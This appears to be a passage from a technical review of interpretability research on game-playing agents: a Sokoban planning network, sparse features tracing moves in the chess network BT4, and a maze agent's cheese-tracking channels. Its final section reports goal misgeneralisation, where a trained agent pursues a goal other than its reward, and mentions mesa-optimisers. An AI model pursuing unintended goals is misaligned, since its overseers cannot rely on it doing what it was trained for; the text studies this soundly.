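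- **Stopping it.** Channels that mark targets and obstacles contribute negative values, which keep a route from running past its target or through a wall.
- **Pruning it.** The extension kernels also carry negative values. A negative value at the far end of a route spreads back towards its start and weakens the whole route.
- **Choosing between routes.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so a slightly stronger direction grows and suppresses the others.

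The invented board shows how these parts work together. Each column in the table gives the activation for pushing a box in one direction from one square. The numbers are made up, and the trace is simplified so that every effect travels one square per tick. The real network has several layers and can extend a route further in one tick.

| Tick | B4 down (wall) | B3 down | B2 down | B2 right | C2 right | D2 down |
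|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At tick 1, the image kernels activate both "down" and "right" on the box's square, B2. They also activate "down" on D3, just above the target (not shown). At tick 2, both routes from the box move forward by one square, and the route from the target moves back to D2. "Down" is slightly stronger on B2 and begins to suppress "right".

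At tick 3, the downward route reaches the wall on B4, where the activation becomes negative. Meanwhile, the route to the right joins the one coming back from the target. The negative value spreads to B3 at tick 4 and to B2 at tick 5. After that, "down" can no longer suppress "right", which recovers with support from C2. By tick 6, only the route that solves the level remains.

The network still has to turn the box's route into a step by the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so kernels shift the box's route by one square when they copy it into the agent channels. The agent channels then extend a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the direction on the agent's current square and spread it over the grid, where the output network reads it.

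### Testing the mechanism

The labels in the table of channels came from visual inspection, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked them by intervention. They set the previous values of some channels to zero and recomputed these channels from the previous observation alone. The channels could still hold short-term information but could no longer store a plan over several steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

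Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels directly in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases when they edited the box channels, 53.2% when they edited the agent channels, and 88.1% when they edited both. Editing the channels for the next action succeeded in about 99% of cases, as expected for channels so close to the output. The best earlier success rates with probes were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The researchers think probes did worse because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

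The researchers tested pruning on a 20×20 level in which the route from the target first runs into a dead end. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall instead of abandoning the dead end. They then searched 512 levels for moments when a planned route suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels. Negative values in short-term channels also arise from competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

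The researchers tested this competition on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the activations for one route disappeared within a few steps. After they removed the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

Understanding the mechanism also helped repair a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40×40 version of the dead-end level. With larger factors, it could get stuck on a wrong route while the activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

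Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition.

### What the account leaves unexplained

Of the 96 channels, 21 have no clear meaning. Editing both the box and agent channels still fails in about 12% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future movements. The correlation was 0.66 for the box channels and 0.48 for the channels that combine several directions. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the simple model they used cannot capture rejected routes or the gradual growth of a plan.

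The account also does not explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, moves another box, and then returns to the first to save steps. Nor does the account explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses even when the best plan stays the same.

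### Comparison with textbook bidirectional search

A bidirectional search program explores forward from the starting position and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. If there are three choices at every step and the solution has ten steps, a forward search may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches examine only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 in total. Sokoban suits this method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

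Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that every search algorithm needs, and these make the differences clear:

| Component | Textbook bidirectional search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of a state | The whole position, with the player and every box | Directions of movement stored square by square |
| Prediction of what an action does | The exact rules of the game | Kernels that move activation to the next square, and negative values at obstacles |
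| Choice of what to explore next | One position at a time, from a list | All routes at once, preferably straight ahead |
| Choice of the final plan | A route on which the two searches meet | The direction with the strongest activation on the box's square |

The network's method is fast because it works on all squares at once. But it never represents a complete future position, and a route that is good for one box may prevent another from reaching a target. The network must resolve these conflicts through further interactions between channels. The researchers understand these interactions less well than how a single route grows.

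The network also doesn't compare the lengths of finished routes. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by writing two partly finished routes into its hidden state, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of completion, but chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two. In normal play, the network usually chooses short routes because it finishes them first. By contrast, a textbook search that explores positions in order of distance finds a shortest route by design.

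### Does the agent plan?

Two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning have strong support. The network forms sequences of future actions, which researchers can decode with probes or read directly from path channels, and changing these sequences changes what the agent does.

It is harder to establish whether the agent evaluates plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by comparing the values of several plans. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the number of thinking steps a level required did not match the amount of work it takes A*, a standard search program. The later study of the weights weakens this conclusion because it found simultaneously active alternative routes and a mechanism that selects one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues now interpret the path activations as something like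 a value, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and both effects spread along a route.

The experiment with the two partly finished routes shows how limited this value is. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so a full estimate of return would favour the shorter route, but the activations mainly reflect whether a route connects a box to a target without meeting an obstacle. The network still meets the second condition in a narrow sense, because it predicts a consequence when it detects that a push would lead into a wall before the agent makes that push.

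Every part of this process is a simple local rule, such as "continue straight on" or "weaken a route that meets a wall". This doesn't favor the heuristic account, because an ordinary search program also consists of simple rules applied many times. The heuristic account would be a real alternative if the network had stored responses to particular arrangements of boxes and walls. The evidence counts against this, since the same kernels operate on every square, the routes adapt to walls that appear during play, and the method works on boards far larger than any in training. The method also explains why thinking steps help, because more ticks let routes extend further and let negative values travel back. This benefit appeared during training together with the two concepts.

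Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist, meaning trained systems that themselves pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The network fits this definition if connecting boxes to targets counts as a goal and the path activations count as a measure of success. The result is weak evidence about agents in general, because the weight-level analysis covers one architecture and one game, both of which make planning unusually easy to learn and to see. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrent layers and preliminary results from a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

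## Splitting a chess network into sparse features and tracing a move

Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret most of the Sokoban network's channels by inspection, but this is rarely possible with chess networks. BT4, one of Leela's stronger networks, has 1,024 activations for each square, and most of its neurons have no clear meaning to a chess player. Researchers have therefore borrowed a technique from work on language models. They train sparse replacements for the network's layers and use the replacements' features to trace how the network chooses a move.

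### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately with a wide row of neurons. The usual explanation for why these neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons represent three facts about a position. A pinned knight produces the activations (1, 0), an open file produces (0, 1), and a king trapped on its back rank produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both the pinned knight and the trapped king. If the three facts rarely occur together, later layers can tell them apart by using both neurons, but a researcher who looks at only one neuron cannot.

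The sparse autoencoder from the first section can recover such directions at one point in the network, but it doesn't explain how the features there produce the features at the next point. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an autoencoder's feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Patching can show that one feature affects another on a particular input, but the result may not hold for other inputs. In their example, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one text, and the experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would activate it too.

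### Transcoders for the feed-forward layers

A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for a feed-forward layer. It takes the layer's input $x$ and learns to produce the layer's output $y$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues instead used ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_E$ that determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_D$ that the feature adds to the output.

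These vectors make the connections between layers easy to calculate. In a language model, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same word, is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

If $d_i$ is (2, 1, 0) and $e_j$ is (1, 1, 5), the product in brackets is 3, and an activation $z_i$ of 0.4 contributes 1.2. Only $z_i$ depends on the input, so the product in brackets describes a general connection between the two features.

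Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether people could interpret the features. They mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features and judged each without knowing which type it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

### Rank-one units in place of attention heads

Transcoders do not cover attention, which is a serious gap in chess because pieces act on distant squares. Attention heads are also hard to interpret individually. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 that failed for more than 90% of them. It proposes that heads have their own form of superposition, in which one head does several jobs and several heads share one job.

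Their method, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of simpler units. Each unit $h$ computes attention weights in the usual way, but it reads only one number from each square and writes in only one direction:

$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{xW_Q^h\,(xW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad v_j^h = w_V^h\cdot x_j, \qquad z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,v_j^h$$

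Here $A_{ij}^h$ is the weight with which square $i$ draws on square $j$, and $v_j^h$ is the number the unit reads from square $j$. The unit's activation $z_i^h$ multiplies a fixed output vector $w_O^h$. The unit is called "rank-one" because it maps a single input direction to a single output direction. Only the units with the largest activations on a square contribute to the result.

The individual terms $A_{ij}^h v_j^h$, called the z-pattern, show how much each square contributes to an activation. Suppose, for a unit on h7, d3 has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5, and every other square has a value of 0. The unit's activation is 4, all of it from d3.

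For Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 heads per layer, He and colleagues trained about 6,000 units per layer, of which 64 could be active at each word. About a quarter of the units reproduced work that the original model had spread over several heads. Groups of 64 units share the weights that determine where they attend, so the units are not fully independent. Giving each unit its own smaller set of these weights made the reconstruction much worse. Most of the units were also inactive, so much of the computation was wasted.

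### Features of a chess network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to BT4, a network of 15 layers with 32 attention heads each. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of Lichess's mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of its mate-in-five puzzles.

They trained one transcoder and one Lorsa module per layer, each with 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. The training data was 12.5 million positions (800 million squares) from human games on Lichess. BT4's attention includes a module that adjusts the attention weights based on the whole board, so the Lorsa modules had to copy it. Training for the Lorsa modules started from BT4's original attention weights.

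Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of features from 1 to 5. The first score was for how consistent a feature's activations were, and the second was for how complex the pattern seemed:

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The attention features had a disadvantage in this comparison, because the players did not see their z-patterns.

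Chess also allows a stricter test. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of a selection of features and had a program check it on real positions. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. A feature counts as active only above 10% of its maximum activation. The table gives some of the results, with layers numbered from 0 to 14:

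| Proposed meaning | Type and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square that the player's bishop can reach | Attention, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Target square of the network's preferred move | Transcoder, 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Starting square of that move | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square of the same colour as the player's king | Attention, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
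| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Check that costs the player a rook or queen | Transcoder, 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Pawn capture that gives check or attacks the queen | Transcoder, 13 | 74.0% | 7.7% |

Features for pieces and their movements passed easily, but recall was below 40% for five of the six features that Lin and colleagues classify as complex tactics. They attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which the stand-in divides one human concept among several narrower features. For instance, a feature for mate threats might respond only when the threat is in a corner, while other features cover the rest of the board.

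The numbers could result from a concept being split across several features or from a wrong label. The feature for squares of the king's colour is active on only about one in twelve such squares, so it must also depend on something else, and its perfect precision does not show what that is. To show that a concept has been split, one would need to find the other features and check that together they cover the missing cases.

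### Building the pathway for a move

To find out which features lead to a move, Lin and colleagues change one feature at a time in the running network:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,a\,w$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations on a square, $a$ is the feature's activation and $w$ is its output direction. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature's contribution, which is an ablation. They build what they call a reasoning pathway for a move $m$ as follows:

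1. Run BT4 on the position and list the active features. With 30 of each type on 64 squares in 15 layers, there can be 57,600.
2. Ablate each feature and record how much the probability of $m$ changes.
3. Keep the 200 features with the largest influence.
4. For every pair of these features in successive stages of the network, ablate the earlier one and measure the relative change in the later one's activation, $(a_j' - a_j)/a_j$.
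5. Draw an arrow between the two if the change exceeds 10%.
6. Group features with similar meanings so that people can read the diagram.

The arrow between two features stays if ablating one lowers the other's activation from 2.0 to 1.5, a 25% change, but is removed if the activation falls only to 1.9, a 5% change. Step 4 relies on experiments rather than on the product $d_i\cdot e_j$, which works best when each layer simply adds its output to a running total, without Leela's rescaling.

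The choice of −1 for $\alpha$ does not seem to matter much. When Lin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 for random features in 100 positions, the probability of the preferred move changed almost linearly, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. A more serious limitation is that the algorithm tests features individually. If two features can substitute for each other, removing either one has little effect, and the algorithm may discard both.

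*Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic project on language models, follows the computation through a replacement model in which a transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers. Lin and colleagues use such replacements only to choose what to change, and BT4 itself computes everything that follows, so the measured effects are those on the real network. But an arrow between two features shows only that one affects the other, possibly through parts of the computation that no feature captures.

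### A missed mate in one

Their main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move. White's queen on h3 captures the pawn on h7 (Qxh7+), and the black king can't take the queen because White's bishop on d3 guards h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for fxg7+, in which a pawn captures the knight on g7, and 26.1% for the queen capture Qxd7. Lin and colleagues built a pathway for each move and drew three findings from these pathways.

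Three attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 are active on h7, and their z-patterns point to d3. They seem to carry the information that the bishop on d3 guards h7. Zeroing their attention weights from h7 to d3 lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.75% to 23.35%, a drop of 0.28 in log-odds. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, a drop of 4.05.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to cross-layer superposition, in which features in several layers redundantly carry the same information. The three features' output directions have cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features, so a double subtraction could cancel copies of the information elsewhere. However, it also pushes the activations past zero, so the collapse to 0.7% may partly reflect a state that the network never reaches in normal play. The first experiment is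 better evidence of the three features' contribution, which is modest.

**The rook's defence.** Black has a rook on f7, but the knight on g7 blocks its path to h7. One attention feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32%, a drop of 1.37 in log-odds. Several later features on h7 also changed. One that marks targets for the queen disappeared, and one for mating squares weakened by 31.5%. This is the clearest of the three findings because the copied activation has a definite meaning in chess and the network's response fits that meaning.

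**The pawn on g2.** White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, yet removing it makes BT4 choose Qxh7+. Ablating the feature that detects this pawn in the first layer has almost the same effect:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

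Lin and colleagues found that ablating the pawn feature weakened a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%. The queen-exchange feature is usually stronger when the queen is protected, with a correlation of 0.52. After the ablation, a feature for checks by an opposing rook or queen also disappeared from g2 and appeared on g7. They conclude that the pawn makes White's defence look secure, which biases BT4 towards cautious moves, and they call this state "defensive fixation".

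The close match between the last two columns is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. The evidence for the rest of the explanation is weaker. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature's contribution raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.62 percentage points. In log-odds, that is an increase of 0.17, compared with 3.17 for ablating the pawn feature. Copying the feature for checks from g2 to g7 lowered fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%, a log-odds drop of 0.14, compared with 3.83 for the ablation. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore come through other paths in the network. A pawn on g2 also guards h3, where the queen stands, so removing it changes the merits of every move that leaves the queen there. The experiment identifies a fact that changes which of the three moves the network prefers, but it doesn't explain why the network fails to rank an immediate mate first when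 the pawn is present.

### Separate pathways for different moves

The three candidate moves seemed to rely mostly on different features, and Lin and colleagues tested whether this holds in general. For each position, they took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two preferred moves. Path overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$O = \frac{|V_1\cap V_2|}{|V_1\cup V_2|}$$

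They call a position confident if the probabilities of the two moves differ by at least 0.8, and confused if they differ by at most 0.2. The last column below converts each average into an approximate number of shared features:

| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
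| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

Two further measures, path cohesion and path coupling, use the relative changes from step 4 of the algorithm. Cohesion is the average effect of ablating a feature on later features in the same pathway, and coupling is the average effect on later features in the other move's pathway. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Cohesion was also higher than coupling in the other groups, including confused positions.

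Lin and colleagues interpret these results as parallel reasoning, with the network processing candidate moves largely separately. This fits Cruz's finding that one attention head handled two lines of play with hardly any exchange between them. But part of the separation follows from the architecture, because the policy head scores each move from the activations of its start and end squares. In 1,000 random positions, features on the preferred move's two squares accounted for a growing share of all the influence as the layers progressed, close to 100% by layer 14.

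The low overlap in confident positions may also have a simpler cause. If the two moves' probabilities differ by at least 0.8, the second move's probability cannot exceed 0.1. Ablations then change it very little, so noise can determine which features are listed. Lin and colleagues mostly restrict their diagrams to moves above 25% for this reason. The confused positions are a fairer test, and the two moves still share only about 15 of 100 features in them.

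Neither measure shows that the network compares the moves before the output layer. Low coupling may even suggest little comparison between the features that matter most.

### A network that imitates people

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe an architecture that Leela also uses, and they trained a version called MAIA-3 to predict the moves of human players. It predicts 57.1% of them correctly. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on layers 3 and 4 of an earlier checkpoint. In such a transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and of later ones:

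$$\hat{y}_3 = D_{33}\,a_3, \qquad \hat{y}_4 = D_{34}\,a_3 + D_{44}\,a_4$$

Here $a_3$ and $a_4$ are the feature activations in the two layers, and the matrices $D$ hold the output directions. The formula leaves out constants. With this design, a single feature can represent information that an ordinary transcoder would have to repeat in each layer.

Monroe and colleagues selected the first 20 features of each layer to inspect. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is a fairer sample than a list of good examples. They describe 38 of them, marking six as not interpretable and one as only partly interpretable. The rest include features for a square from which a knight can give check, an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank, and an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. One feature responds either to a rook in the corner or to a possible move by a centre pawn, so training did not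 remove every mixture of meanings.

The labels come from the positions that activate each feature most strongly, and Monroe and colleagues did not test them with rules or interventions. They call their results preliminary. They report a sparsity of 0.90. If this means that 90% of the 8,192 features are inactive, about 800 are active at once, compared with 30 in the transcoders for BT4.

MAIA-3 also learned from a different signal than BT4, the moves that people play. In MAIA-3, a feature for a pinned knight helps predict what people will do with the knight, whether or not their move is good. Finding similar features in both networks would therefore not show that the features play the same role.

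Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the steps of a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical model with a known circuit. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same output, and common sparsity penalties encourage this. In MAIA-3, for example, a feature in layer 3 might write directly to the output of layer 4, even though the network itself needs an intermediate step. This would be especially misleading in a study of look-ahead, where the number of steps is part of the question.

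### Adding the action to the training objective

Most sparse features come from training that rewards accurate reconstruction of activations, whether or not those activations affect what an agent does. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a term to favour the activations that do. Their agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), in which a player puts objects into buckets and has to infer an unstated rule by seeing which moves the game accepts.

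The game uses one of two rules, each of which assigns every shape to one of four buckets. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under the first rule and bucket 1 under the second. No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so a single move reveals which rule applies. The agent is a six-layer transformer that first learned to imitate successful moves and then trained on reward over 10,000 episodes. With its parameters fixed, it typically tries one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects its move.

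The autoencoder turns the agent's activations $h$ into sparse features $z$ and minimises

$$\lVert \hat{h} - h\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert z\rVert_1 + \alpha\lVert G(z) - \ell\rVert^2$$

The first two terms are standard. In the third, $\ell$ is the agent's list of action scores before the softmax, and $G$ is a linear function that estimates these scores from the features. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.1.

Tan and colleagues then looked for features that indicate which shape or bucket the agent had chosen. For each choice, they grouped all features with a precision of at least 80% and checked whether at least one was active:

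| Choice | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

A group of features can be less precise than any of its members. Suppose two features are both active on the same eight correct decisions, and each is also active on two wrong ones where the other is inactive. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but the group is active on 12 decisions, only eight of them correct, so its precision is 67%.

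Some features have clearer descriptions. One is active when the agent starts an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This feature seems to mark a guess made before the agent has any evidence about the rule. Another is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2. These moves consistently succeed, as they should once the agent has identified the first rule.

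The added term makes the results harder to interpret. The agent outputs an object's position and a bucket, so the term directly encourages features that reveal the bucket, and perfect recall for buckets is unsurprising. Tan and colleagues give no results for an autoencoder without the term, so it is unclear how much the term helps. They also did not change any features to see whether the agent would act differently, so the features may reflect its choices without causing them.

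### How far the methods transfer from language models

The main advantage of using a game is that a program can check a label. For example, a short program can decide whether a bishop attacks h7, while there is no comparable rule for deciding whether a passage of text is ironic. The rules of chess also made the rook experiment possible, because they let Lin and colleagues work out in advance how a defended pawn should affect the mate.

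Automatic labelling has transferred less well from text to chess. With text, a language model can describe a feature from examples, and the description can be scored on how well it fits. When He and colleagues used such scores to compare their attention units with autoencoder features, the units did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and equally well in 15. For BT4, Lin and colleagues gave language models the board, the active squares and the sources of the attention features' activations, but the descriptions were still unreliable. The stand-ins for BT4 contain 491,520 features in total, and the published table of rules covers 21. Lin and colleagues found many features easier to understand as part of a pathway than on their own, which could help people interpret them but makes them harder to label in bulk.

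The stand-ins also leave out part of what BT4 computes. In every layer, their average error was below 30% of the size of the original output, and they explained more than 60% of its variance, leaving up to 40% unexplained. Explained variance matters more than average error because a constant part of the output is easy to reproduce but can't distinguish one position from another. The attention stand-ins fit worst in the middle layers, where Jenner and colleagues found that the square of a later move had its strongest effects. Lin and colleagues measured each stand-in separately and did not report how well BT4 would play with all of them in place.

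Pathways built from ablations also don't explain why a unit attends to one square rather than another. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how Lorsa's developers later combined it with transcoders in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The combined method lists the pairs of features that lead a unit to attend from one position to another. In chess, the same technique could show why a unit on h7 draws on the bishop's square rather than another piece's.

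Beyond Qxh7+, Lin and colleagues present four more positions, and BT4 finds the right move in all of them. One involves the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used as their example. Its pathway contains rook-attack features on h4, where the rook later gives mate, and an attention feature in layer 14 that carries information back to g6. This is consistent with the earlier patching results and suggests what the information may represent. Another position involves a less obvious knight sacrifice. Its pathway includes an opened file for a rook and a future queen check, but nothing that explicitly represents how the knights work together.

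The researchers themselves chose these positions and grouped the features in the diagrams. A stronger test would be to choose positions at random, use each pathway to predict how a particular change would affect the move, and count how often the predictions are right.

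## Finding the goal an agent pursues and changing it from inside

A chess network that plays well is presumably playing to win, but other agents' goals are harder to identify because several goals can explain the same successful behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward there because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

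Suppose the five-square grid from the first section has a single coin, always on E, and the agent always starts on C. An agent that follows the rule "go right" takes the same two steps and gets the same return of 0.9 as one that follows "go to the coin", so training on reward doesn't favor either rule. Which one the agent learns depends on which its network picks up more easily, and the difference shows only when someone moves the coin to A.

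Langosco and colleagues built the same ambiguity into mazes, where a mouse earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. They trained 15 networks, each with the cheese in a region of a different size in the top-right corner. If the region is a single square, going to the cheese and going to the corner lead to the same place. In a 5×5 region, a mouse that went only to the corner square would sometimes miss the cheese, but heading for the top right would still be correct for most of the journey. When the researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze, the networks kept using location as a substitute for the cheese unless the training region had been quite large.

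### Which mazes lead the agent to the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside the network trained with the 5×5 region, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. They first tested it in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

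Mini and colleagues then tested whether properties of the maze could predict the outcome. They used logistic regression, which gives each property a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Of the 11 properties they tried, six did better on their own than always guessing "cheese". Many of these six were strongly correlated, so the researchers repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the three whose weights never changed sign:

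- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Together, the distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, with a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts.

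The last property is surprising, because only the number of steps affects the agent's return. Mini and colleagues infer that being visually close to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this effect is the weakest of the three, since leaving the property out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. In the 13 networks trained with regions from 3×3 to 15×15, its weight was zero in three and positive in one, while the weights of the other two properties were negative in all 13.

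### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 whose high values followed it.

The researchers tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but also carry other information. The contrast was smaller across every open square of 30 mazes, where action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 randomly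 selected channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

The researchers also edited the channels by hand. They set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5 at the position of a chosen square, and the agent often walked towards that square. To measure this, they removed the cheese and computed

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i|s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where $a_0$ to $a_{t-1}$ are the $t$ steps of the direct path to the target. $P$ is a kind of average probability per step, so a long path does not score lower merely because it is long. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average over all targets was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. These numbers are not success rates. An agent that takes each correct step with a probability of 0.695 has only a 2.6% chance of completing a ten-step path without a mistake.

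$P$ fell substantially as the target lay further from the route between the agent's starting point in the bottom left and the top-right corner. The unedited network also rarely heads for squares far from this route, so Mini and colleagues divided the edited value by the unedited one. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edits helped even where they seldom brought the agent to its target. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese besides the 11 channels.

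### Steering with pairs of mazes

Another way to change the agent's course is to compare two runs of the network. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. They call the difference the cheese vector, and they added it to the activations with a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$g' = g + \alpha\,(g_{\text{cheese}} - g_{\text{no cheese}})$$

With $\alpha = -1$, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but $\alpha = +1$ had little effect.

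They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which an open path reached further into the top right. Adding this vector drew the agent more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

### A goal or the location of an object

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals and represents them redundantly. "Goal" here can mean a destination the agent heads for under certain conditions (the behavioural sense) or activations that change the destination when edited (the internal sense). The network can have a goal in either sense without computing how desirable the cheese is. The internal evidence mostly concerns one goal, since the researchers found channels for the cheese but none for the corner.

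The channels may only pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, and not represent a goal. Several results fit this reading. Subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese in all but a few mazes. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the agent pursue the cheese more, which is what one would expect if the agent could already see it. When the researchers copied in activations for cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent mostly went to the top right anyway, just as it often ignores real cheese that is far away.

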